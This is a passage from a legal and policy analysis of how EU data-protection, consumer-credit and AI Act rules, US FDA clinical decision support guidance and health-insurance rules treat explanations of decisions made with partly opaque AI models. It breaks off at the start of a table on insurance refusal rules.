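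The explanation must be clear and comprehensible. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that it must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. Górski considers this the central provision for credit scoring because Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which creates a separate right to an explanation, applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.

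The directive also limits the information a model may use. Lenders must assess people on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. They may not use social networks as a source. These limits could help applicants as much as the explanation does, because they give a refused applicant a standard for judging the lender's reasons. If a lender tells her that the shops she visits lowered her score, she can ask why that was relevant.

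The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000. It would probably not have helped CK, because an ordinary monthly phone contract does not usually count as credit. It also places the duty on the lender, which may not know how a credit bureau calculated the consumer's score. Either the lender will have to get enough information from the bureau, or the consumer will have to ask the bureau separately under the GDPR.

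A simpler score makes both requests easier to answer. In 2025 SCHUFA announced that it would replace its main score with one that adds up points for 12 published criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, so that people can work out their own result. This is close to an inherently interpretable model, and every individual score could be explained. The score would not fully explain a loan decision, because each bank still decides what score is good enough and what else to consider.

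### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The changes were still a proposal in August 2026. According to PPC Land, they would replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which an organisation may make automated decisions. The new text would explicitly allow an organisation to decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision.

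The first change is small because the Court of Justice already reads Article 22 as a ban with three exceptions, which is close to a list of permitted cases. The second would matter more. At present, someone can argue that an automated refusal was not "necessary" for a contract because a loan officer could have handled the application. The proposal would remove that argument, making it easier for a lender to use a black box to decide its residual applications without human involvement.

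PPC Land suggests that the new text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. It might have, but Uber would presumably still have had to show that deactivating drivers met one of the conditions.

The right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) applies to automated decisions. If lenders removed loan officers from the process and lawmakers left Article 15 unchanged, more applicants would be entitled to an explanation, although fewer would have a person consider their application before it was refused.

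### Whether a lawful explanation helps people contest a decision

Górski argues that companies can satisfy the rules on explanation without helping anyone, which he calls "regulatory fiction". Some people learn only that a black box was involved. Others get formulas and weights but no explanation of how these relate to their circumstances. In both cases the company can show a regulator that it sent an explanation, but the applicant cannot use it to contest the decision.

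Górski's remedy draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and what justifies it. A judge may sense early in a trial who should win, but she must still justify the result in writing with law and evidence, and an appeal court reviews her written reasons. Górski wants lenders to do something similar. A technical explanation might be that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards her refusal. A justification would also have to show that the lender was legally entitled to hold her age against her. On his reading, the right to an explanation includes both.

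He is right that a technical explanation can leave out what a person most needs to know, which is whether the reason was lawful. But his own example suggests that such explanations are more useful than he allows. An applicant who learns that she would have been approved at age 50 has strong grounds for an age discrimination complaint. She would not have those grounds if the lender had sent her only a well-written legal justification.

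A justification is useful alongside a faithful explanation but dangerous as a substitute for one, most of all for residual decisions. A lender that does not know why its black box refused someone can still find high debts in her file and write a persuasive letter about them. The letter would justify the refusal without explaining it. If she then showed that her debts were lower than the lender believed, the black box might refuse her again for the reason that nobody had found. Judges can also give reasons that justify a decision without explaining it, but a judge decides the case herself, and an appeal court can overturn the result if her reasons fail.

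Górski's criticism also applies better to what companies have been doing than to what the law requires. In CK's case, the Court of Justice ruled that a bare formula is not a sufficient explanation. The explanation must describe the principles actually applied and enable the person to contest the decision. National authorities have begun to build on this ruling. PPC Land reports that a German court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it had calculated individual scores, and that the Dutch authority published a 31-page draft in April 2026 on how specific an explanation must be. Courts can go further without new legislation, for instance by asking a lender to show that a factor was relevant under the Consumer Credit Directive.

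Few people will ask a court to enforce their rights, and courts cannot easily change that. The Dutch authority found in 2026 that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. CK knew her rights, and an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but when her case went back to Vienna in February 2025, a judge still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell her about a €10-a-month contract.

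## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets conditions for supplying and using AI systems in areas where errors can seriously harm people, including credit scoring. It does not require a system to be able to explain a minimum share of its decisions, so a hybrid model that can explain 90% of them can probably comply. The supplier must tell lenders enough to use the model properly, and lenders must assign competent people to oversee it.

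Article 86 of the Act separately gives people a right to an explanation. This right matters most when a human makes the final decision with advice from an AI system, because the GDPR usually gives no such right in those cases. Article 86 formally applies already, though lenders have good arguments that it does not yet bind them. The other duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

### Which systems are high-risk

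An AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Article 6(1) covers AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, access to public benefits and judging whether people are creditworthy. A bank's credit model is therefore high-risk, but its fraud model is not, because Annex III leaves out systems that detect financial fraud.

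A provider can argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, and a credit score is a profile of someone's finances. A lender therefore cannot exempt its credit-scoring model from the high-risk rules by having a loan officer make the final decision.

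Explainability does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. A short list of rules that an algorithm has learned from past borrowers is generally as high-risk as a neural network that does the same job. A hybrid model has one purpose, so the provider has to treat all of it as high-risk, not just the black box that decides the last 10% of applications.

### How duties divide between provider and deployer

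The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses it. If a software company sells a credit model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both.

| Provision | Who owes the duty | Who benefits | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Information for interpreting and using outputs |
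| Article 14 | Provider | The deployer's staff | A design that people can oversee |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Supervisors and affected people | Proper use, competent overseers and logs |
| Article 86 | Deployer | The affected person | An explanation of one decision |

The first three are duties to understand the system, and Article 86 is a duty to give reasons. Górski, who wrote about the credit directive, points out that several of the Act's provisions give banks special treatment because financial law already regulates them. For example, a bank can meet part of its monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it.

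The provider of a credit model checks its own compliance before selling it, so the company that built a hybrid is the first to judge whether it is transparent enough. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and confirms that only biometric systems, among the uses in Annex III, may need an outside assessor. The proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR belongs to the same package but is a separate law.

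### Article 13: enough transparency to use the output

Article 13(1), as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, requires a high-risk system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The qualification suggests that a system may lack this ability altogether. If a hybrid system's rules explain 90% of its decisions, the provider would describe how they do so and should make clear that they do not explain the rest.

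In the Act, "sufficiently transparent" could describe either the system or each output. The provider has to comply before any lender has used the system, so an authority can only judge the design. The Act also requires an appropriate "degree" of transparency, which fits a system better than a single decision. But the transparency is meant to let lenders interpret outputs, and a lender has to decide what to do with every output, including those the system cannot explain.

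The most sensible reading is that an authority judges the system once, based on whether a lender could properly use every kind of output it produces. On this reading, a provider that gave excellent explanations for nine outputs in ten but no usable information about the tenth would fail.

Information can be usable without explaining a decision, however. An officer can interpret a predicted default risk of 5% without knowing why the model gave it, if she knows that about five in a hundred applicants with that score default. But she also needs accurate information about residual cases in particular. In the earlier example, defaults among residual borrowers were 60% higher than predicted, but the overall figures barely showed it. If the instructions contained only the overall figures, she would trust the residual scores far too much.

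A provider could meet Article 13 by marking each of the 10,000 residual decisions and reporting their accuracy separately, without having to explain any of them.

### Article 14: people who can disregard the system

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and correctly interpret the output. They must also be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

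An officer must be able to disregard the system's output in every decision, so explaining 90% of decisions does not help with the other 10%. But she can reject a score without knowing how the model calculated it if she has other evidence, such as payslips or how accurate the score has been for similar applicants. If the system showed her only a score and gave her two minutes, she could still reject it but would have no sensible way to decide whether to.

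The Act does not require a person to review every decision. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context. A hybrid helps a lender target its reviews because it identifies the applications its rules could not settle, whereas a lender with an ordinary black box cannot tell which applications most need review. If the rules leave 10,000 of 100,000 applications a year unsettled and an officer needs half an hour for each, reviewing them takes 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. Reviewing all 100,000 would take about 31. The lender could decide the applications its rules settle without individual review, subject to the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, and check samples of them.

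### Article 86: an explanation for the person affected

Article 86 applies when a deployer makes a decision about a person based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

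There are three exceptions:

- The right does not cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks.
- EU or national law can restrict it.
- It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right.

High-risk products that are not also listed in Annex III are outside Article 86 too.

Article 86 still applies to some credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive and the GDPR together do not cover every borrower. Someone refused a mortgage by a loan officer who consulted a score from a black-box system may have only Article 86 to rely on. Górski's view that the third exception removes credit scoring from Article 86 therefore goes too far.

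An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. This is fair for fully automated decisions but less convincing when a person takes part, because the GDPR right does not cover most of those decisions.

### Explaining a residual decision under Article 86

Suppose the earlier lender's 100,000 applications are for mortgages, and officers decide the 10,000 that fixed rules don't settle after seeing the black box's score. The lender can easily describe the system's role to one of these 10,000 applicants. It can tell her that fixed rules settle most applications, that none of the rules applied to hers, and that an officer decided it with the help of a risk score.

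The main elements of the decision are harder to explain. Article 86 concerns the lender's decision, which may rest on much more than the model's output. If the officer refused the application for reasons of her own, those reasons are the main elements, and the lender can give them without understanding how the model works.

This works only if the officer's reasons decided the outcome. In the earlier example, a test with hidden scores suggested that officers refused about 1,400 applicants only because of the score. An officer might truthfully write that one of these applicants had an irregular income, but she would have approved the mortgage if she had not seen the score. A letter that mentioned only the income would leave out a main element of the decision.

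The hidden-score test gives an estimate of how many such refusals there are without identifying them. A lender could find them by having officers record a provisional decision before they see the score. Where an approval then turned into a refusal, the lender would know that it had to explain the score, perhaps by working out which changes to the application would have lowered the risk enough. If it could not do that, it could let the officer's first decision stand. (Where officers follow the score so closely that the GDPR treats the decision as automated, the applicant can use the GDPR right instead.)

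### Whether a general description is enough

Under a narrow reading of the right to an explanation, a lender could send everyone the same account of how its system works and which factors usually count most. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court read the comparable GDPR right in roughly this way, requiring only the weights that apply across all cases. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, wanted companies to give both the general weights and the reasons for the particular result. The Court has since required an explanation of the individual result, so the narrow reading has lost most of its support under the GDPR. That ruling does not settle the meaning of Article 86, which is worded differently.

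Górski, who favours a broader reading, gives the example of a model that generally gives income 50% of the weight but decided one applicant's case on her credit history. A description of how the model generally works would be accurate, but it would lead her to try to improve her income instead of her credit history.

He also compares the bank to a judge who relies on an expert witness. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they cannot simply write in a judgment that the expert decided the case. By the same reasoning, a bank could not just tell an applicant that her score was too low. The comparison is too favorable to the bank, because a court can question an expert about her reasoning in a way that nobody can question a black box.

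Article 86 seems to require a case-specific explanation, because "the decision taken" refers to one decision, and its main elements can differ from one applicant to the next. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), published by Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), calls the explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. A purely general account would give applicants little basis for doing either, which would defeat much of the purpose of the right.

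The phrase "main elements" limits what the applicant can demand. The lender does not have to reconstruct every step of the calculation, and a reliable account of the two or three factors that decided the case should be enough.

### Whether the Act allows black boxes

In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) interpret Articles 13 and 14 strictly. They say designers must ensure that human operators can understand how a high-risk system works, which promotes "transparency by design rather than relying on post-hoc explainability". If the law requires this, the residual 10% of a hybrid is a serious problem, because its workings are opaque by design.

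On the opposing reading, an opaque model remains lawful if the provider documents it properly and people can oversee it. Górski comes close to this view. He reads Articles 13 and 14 mainly as giving deployers the tools and knowledge to interpret outputs. He also draws on European data protection guidance under which a company need not disclose a model's inner workings if it explains which data it used, why they were relevant and how the resulting profile affected the decision.

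The legislation favours the permissive reading. Under Article 14, overseers must take account of the interpretation tools and methods available, a provision that would have little purpose if only inherently interpretable models could comply. The European Parliament and Council also added a list of the technologies that outside assessors may examine when they check high-risk systems. The list includes generative AI and agentic AI, which suggests that lawmakers thought such systems could comply. A recital in the same regulation includes "a lack of transparency" among the risks that the Act's requirements address, alongside bias and poor accuracy. Providers must manage these risks, but nothing in the recital suggests that they must eliminate them.

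The Act allows black boxes under Articles 13 and 14 but still requires case-specific reasons under Article 86. A provider may lawfully sell a hybrid system that produces some outputs nobody can explain, and a bank may lawfully buy it. But the bank breaches Article 86 if it refuses someone a mortgage because of one of those outputs and then cannot identify the main elements of its decision.

### When the duties apply

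The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 86 |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 13, 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

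The right to an explanation in Article 86 still applies from the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a page that sets out the amended text.

A mortgage applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably meet two objections. First, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and lawmakers have postponed the provision that classifies systems as high-risk. Second, every credit model now in use predates the new starting date of December 2027. Article 111(2) exempts the providers and deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before that date, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards.

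Read literally, the exemption covers Article 86, because it applies to the whole Act and not just the design requirements. Article 86 would then have almost no effect for 16 months, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to keep its starting date. The recital on the exemption also discusses only the supply of systems and the need for certification, not explanations for individuals. An applicant could therefore argue that lawmakers meant to spare companies from redesigning old products, not from explaining decisions, although the wording of the exemption more clearly supports the lender.

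A private lender that installs a black-box credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may remain exempt from these duties for as long as it uses the model. Credit models become less accurate as the economy changes, so most lenders will have to update theirs eventually. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data counts as a significant change in design, and lenders will have an incentive to argue that it does not.

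Because of the postponement, applicants may also not know that there is a high-risk system to ask about. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when they use such a system to make or assist decisions about them, but only from December 2027.

### Missing standards and guidelines

Lawmakers postponed the duties largely because the technical standards were late. European standards organisations are supposed to turn general requirements such as "sufficiently transparent" into tests that engineers can apply. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, authorities will presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council cited delays in these standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

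The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. The Council and Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished. In that case, providers would have to decide for themselves how much transparency a hybrid needs.

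The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover transparency, oversight and the deployer's duties. The Act sets no general deadline for them, and the list of articles omits Article 86. The law firm COBALT notes that the Commission has published guidelines on the transparency duties in Article 50, which concern matters such as labelling AI-generated content. Those guidelines will not help a bank explain a refusal.

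### Who owes the explanation and who holds the evidence

The bank must explain the decision, but its suppliers often hold the evidence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) describes a typical AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions that several organisations control. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but may not record the model's version, its configuration or the score threshold for refusal. A supplier may also replace the model after the system has been tested, which changes how the system behaves.

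Missing records are a particular problem for decisions the system cannot explain. A bank can test what would have changed a refusal only if it can still run the model that made it. If the supplier has since replaced that model, the new version may approve the applicant or refuse her for a different reason, and neither result explains the original refusal.

The Act's rules on logs only partly help deployers explain past decisions. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, mainly so that companies can spot risks and monitor how the system is working. It does not generally require a log of the reasons for each output. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them with the records that financial law requires. Article 86 itself sets no time limit for requesting an explanation, so a deployer in a less regulated field, such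 as hiring, could delete its logs after six months and receive a request three months later.

Good records are fairly easy to keep with a hybrid system. For each of the 90,000 decisions it can explain, the log needs to contain the applicant's data, the version of the rules and the rule that applied. For the decisions it can't explain, the bank would also want the black box's score, the threshold, a stored copy of the model and the officer's notes. Of these, a supplier is most likely to refuse to provide the copy of the model.

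Article 13 may not require the provider to give the bank the information it needs to explain a decision to an applicant. The article ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, and the right to an explanation, Article 86, is in another chapter. A provider can therefore argue that it has supplied everything Article 13 requires even if the bank cannot answer an applicant's request.

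Companies that become providers have the strongest rights to a supplier's information. A lender that turns a general-purpose system into a credit scorer, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the original provider must then share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers were not to turn its system into a high-risk one. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and access it needs. Makers of free and open-source components, other than general-purpose models, are exempt. Ordinary deployers, who must give the explanation, have no equivalent right to information from suppliers.

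Public authorities can obtain more information than the bank can. A national body that enforces equality law can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises AI systems, which can request it from the provider or deployer. The equality body could then discover that a model refuses one group more often without good reason, but this does not give an explanation to the person who asked for one. To provide that explanation, a bank buying a hybrid would need a contract that entitles it to see the version history and to rerun old versions of the model on the applicant's data.

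## Clinical software that a doctor must be able to check

In the United States, software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can check the basis of its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may regulate software that does not meet this condition as a device, which usually means judging it on evidence that it is safe and works. A developer can therefore offer good test results instead of explanations, which a lender refusing credit cannot do. The condition protects patients only indirectly, because it concerns what doctors can review and gives patients no right to reasons.

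### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and software must meet all four of its criteria:

- Inputs. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
- Medical information. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
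- Recommendations. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- Independent review. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on any of them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

Many AI tools count as medical devices because of what they analyze or whom they advise, whether or not they can explain their output. A program that reads X-rays is a device even if it can give a faithful reason for every finding, and so is a program that advises patients directly.

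### What developers should disclose

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, recommends four kinds of disclosure for passing the independent-review test:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated it, covering the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies
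- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

Only the last item differs from patient to patient. The developer of a black box could supply the others without explaining any individual recommendation. The guidance mentions machine learning as one possible approach and makes no exception for complex or secret software.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics and has stated its purpose and its intended users and patients. The program still fails the FDA's test because doctors cannot tell which parts of the record it considers, lack details about the data used to develop and test it, and have no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

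A developer with a black box would therefore do well to identify the main factors behind each recommendation, much as a lender must for each refusal. The guidance does not discuss whether a post hoc method is good enough, but a doctor probably could not review the basis of a recommendation from an incorrect list of factors. However, the FDA considers the three gaps "taken together", so the example does not establish that a missing list of factors would be disqualifying by itself.

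Software can also fail the requirement that doctors be able to check it without containing a black box. In another example, a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails because doctors cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, interpreted the exemption more narrowly. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics accused the agency of adding conditions that Congress had not written. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) asked what evidence the agency had on automation bias.

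The FDA issued a revision on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual for the agency to make such changes without seeking public comment.

| Issue | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives one specific recommendation | A device | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
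| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | May receive the same leniency, but not if it predicts, say, a heart attack within 24 hours |
| Advice for urgent decisions | Fails the recommendations criterion | Fails the independent-review criterion |
| Description of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods |

The leniency in the first two rows does little to help opaque software, because a program qualifies only if doctors can independently review its advice. The leniency is also weaker than the exemption, since the software is still legally a device and the FDA could change its policy. The last row helps opaque models more, because a developer that cannot describe a neural network's logic can still describe its general approach.

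### A sepsis alert with reasons for most patients

Suppose a hospital tool warns nurses and doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Short rules trigger 90% of its alerts, and the screen shows the reason, such as a fever with low blood pressure. A neural network triggers the other 10%, and nobody can reliably say why.

The FDA would clearly consider this tool a device. Its guidance lists sepsis alarms as an example, because they give a specific output for an urgent decision and staff are unlikely to have time to review the basis for it. Increasing the coverage to 100% would not change this. Replacing the alarm with a silent risk score probably would not either, if the score predicted sepsis within hours. If the tool analysed hourly heart-rate readings, it would also fail the inputs criterion.

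The share of suggestions a tool can explain starts to matter when the decision is less urgent. Suppose the developer adapts the tool to review patients going home after surgery and suggest ways to prevent infection over the next three months. It can still give reasons for only 90% of its suggestions. Under the statute, doctors must not be meant to rely primarily on "any of such recommendations", which suggests that they must be able to review every one. On this reading, the unexplained 10% disqualifies the tool.

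The developer could reply that the statute concerns what the software is intended to do, that the developer intends doctors to review the advice, and that most of the recommended disclosures describe the system as a whole. This argument is weaker, because a developer that adds a black box knows in advance that doctors will sometimes have no patient-specific reasoning to review. But neither the statute nor the guidance sets a percentage of recommendations that must be explained, so the answer remains uncertain.

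The safest solution would be to show doctors only the rules' suggestions. The developer might instead argue that the rules and the neural network are separate functions, and that only the network is a device. The FDA assesses functions separately when a product combines regulated and unregulated ones, but it does not explain in its guidance whether two methods of producing the same kind of advice count as two functions.

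### A device authorised on its results

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness. It recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in 12 months. No doctor has to interpret the photographs, and the result does not show which features of the photographs it is based on. The developer knows somewhat more, because the system uses neural networks to look for recognisable kinds of damage before it combines the findings.

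The company's trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, none of whom had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. Specialists at an independent centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, without seeing the device's results. The researchers could compare the two verdicts for 819 people:

| Specialists' verdict | Device says refer | Device says retest in 12 months | Correct |
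|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198 people) | 173 | 25 | 87.4% (sensitivity) |
| No more than mild retinopathy (621 people) | 65 | 556 | 89.5% (specificity) |

The FDA accepted these trial results without requiring the device to explain its result for each patient. Explanations could not have exempted it from regulation as a medical device, because it analyses medical images. The trial tested the device in the kind of clinic that would use it, which is much better evidence than a test on stored photographs. But the device missed retinopathy in 25 people, and their results would have given them and their doctors no reason to suspect it.

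Developers may now find it harder to know what evidence is enough. On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

### Information about tools in health records

Hospitals also get information about predictive tools under separate federal rules, but those requirements are about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what these facts cover, including who paid for the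 tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

The 31 facts describe the tool as a whole, so a hospital could read all of them and still not know why the tool flagged a particular patient. But they help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool and check whether it is performing as promised.

ONC proposed removing these requirements as part of a plan to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. It cuts only 14 criteria but still removes both the disclosures and the risk-management duty. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives 28 December as the main effective date, so the old requirements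 still apply in early December.

ONC's main argument is that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients. It also argues that the paperwork deters investment and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. A large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools and monitor their safety. That is a good objection, because even if a nurse on a night shift has little use for details of training data, a purchasing committee can use the information to reject a tool that its developer never tested on patients like the hospital's own.

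A developer that wants to keep its software outside device regulation has to let doctors review the basis of its recommendations, and the FDA's suggested way of doing so includes disclosing the data and the validation results. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes slightly too far when it concludes that the rule against discrimination is the only federal protection left for tools outside FDA review. But developers of exempt software do not have to submit it to the FDA before selling it, so a hospital that wants these disclosures should require them in the purchase contract.

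### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

The independent-review test assumes that doctors who can see the basis of a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each case.

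For some cases, the clinicians also saw predictions from an AI model. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Some models were deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

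Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed this as follows:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 percentage points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians therefore had evidence that the model was wrong but mostly did not use it.

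The study used written cases and one type of explanation, a highlighted image. A sentence such as "the model predicted pneumonia because the patient is 84" might have worked better. Even so, the result is a problem for the independent-review test, because a faithful explanation can still fail to prevent a mistake.

A more recent trial suggests that training does not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. One group, whose advice contained planted errors on three of the cases, scored 73%, while the group given advice without planted errors scored 85%. The trial was small and did not compare advice with and without explanations, but these doctors should have been better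 than most at checking the advice.

### Whether validation protects patients better

These experiments support the argument that regulators should care more about validation than explanation. Medicine has long accepted treatments that work even when no one can explain how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. A trial can measure how many patients a tool helps or harms, including harm from mistakes that doctors fail to catch, while an explanation may only make doctors more confident.

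Evidence about patients' outcomes is beginning to appear. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes a study in which hospitals linked a computer score for deteriorating patients to automatic alerts for emergency teams. The study found 18% lower mortality. The hospitals combined the score with a faster way of calling for help, so the figure does not show how much the score itself contributed. Still, a lower risk of dying matters more to a patient than an explanation of how the software calculated the score.

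The main objection is that average performance is a poor guide to whether a device is right about one patient. In the IDx-DR trial, 173 of the 238 people (73%) whom the device would have referred had more than mild retinopathy. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have the condition, a device with the same sensitivity and specificity would correctly refer about 87 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly refer about 94, so only 48% of its referrals would be right. A doctor who knew only the trial's results could easily put too much trust in a referral.

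Better statistics cannot show a doctor when her patient is unusual. Suppose a sepsis tool flags a patient mainly because of a high white blood cell count. The doctor knows that he is taking steroids, which raise the count without infection, and that the tool has no record of them. If the screen shows that the count was the main factor, she has good reason to doubt the alert, but if it shows only a score, she may give him antibiotics he does not need.

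Explanations are therefore most useful when a doctor has information the software lacks and has time to think about it. This benefit is narrower than the one the independent-review test relies on, and it does not make up for weak validation. If a tool can explain only 90% of its recommendations, validation should cover the other 10% separately, as with a bank's residual decisions, because the doctor is least able to spot mistakes in those cases.

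## Health insurance refusals

Health insurers in the United States may use software to approve a treatment, but several rules require them to have a qualified person make any refusal, to give a specific reason for it, or both. An insurer can therefore use a model that explains none of its decisions, provided the model only approves requests and a clinician decides the rest. Showing that the clinician made the decision is difficult, because her name on the refusal doesn't prove it.

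### Where software enters

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. A doctor sends a request with the patient's records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary and covered. Insurers also review care that has already started, such as a stay in a nursing facility, and stop paying when they think the patient no longer needs it.

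Insurers approve most requests. In 2023, Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's Medicare programme for older and disabled people, decided nearly 50 million requests and refused 3.2 million, or about 6%. These figures come from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

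Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests. Its software approves 90,000, and doctors review the other 10,000 and refuse 6,000. All 6,000 patients can get a doctor's reasons, even if the software is a black box. The lender described earlier also refused 6,000 of its 10,000 residual cases, but it could not explain any of those refusals because its black box had made them.

### Three rules on refusals

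| Rule | What it requires for a refusal | Start |
|---|---|---|
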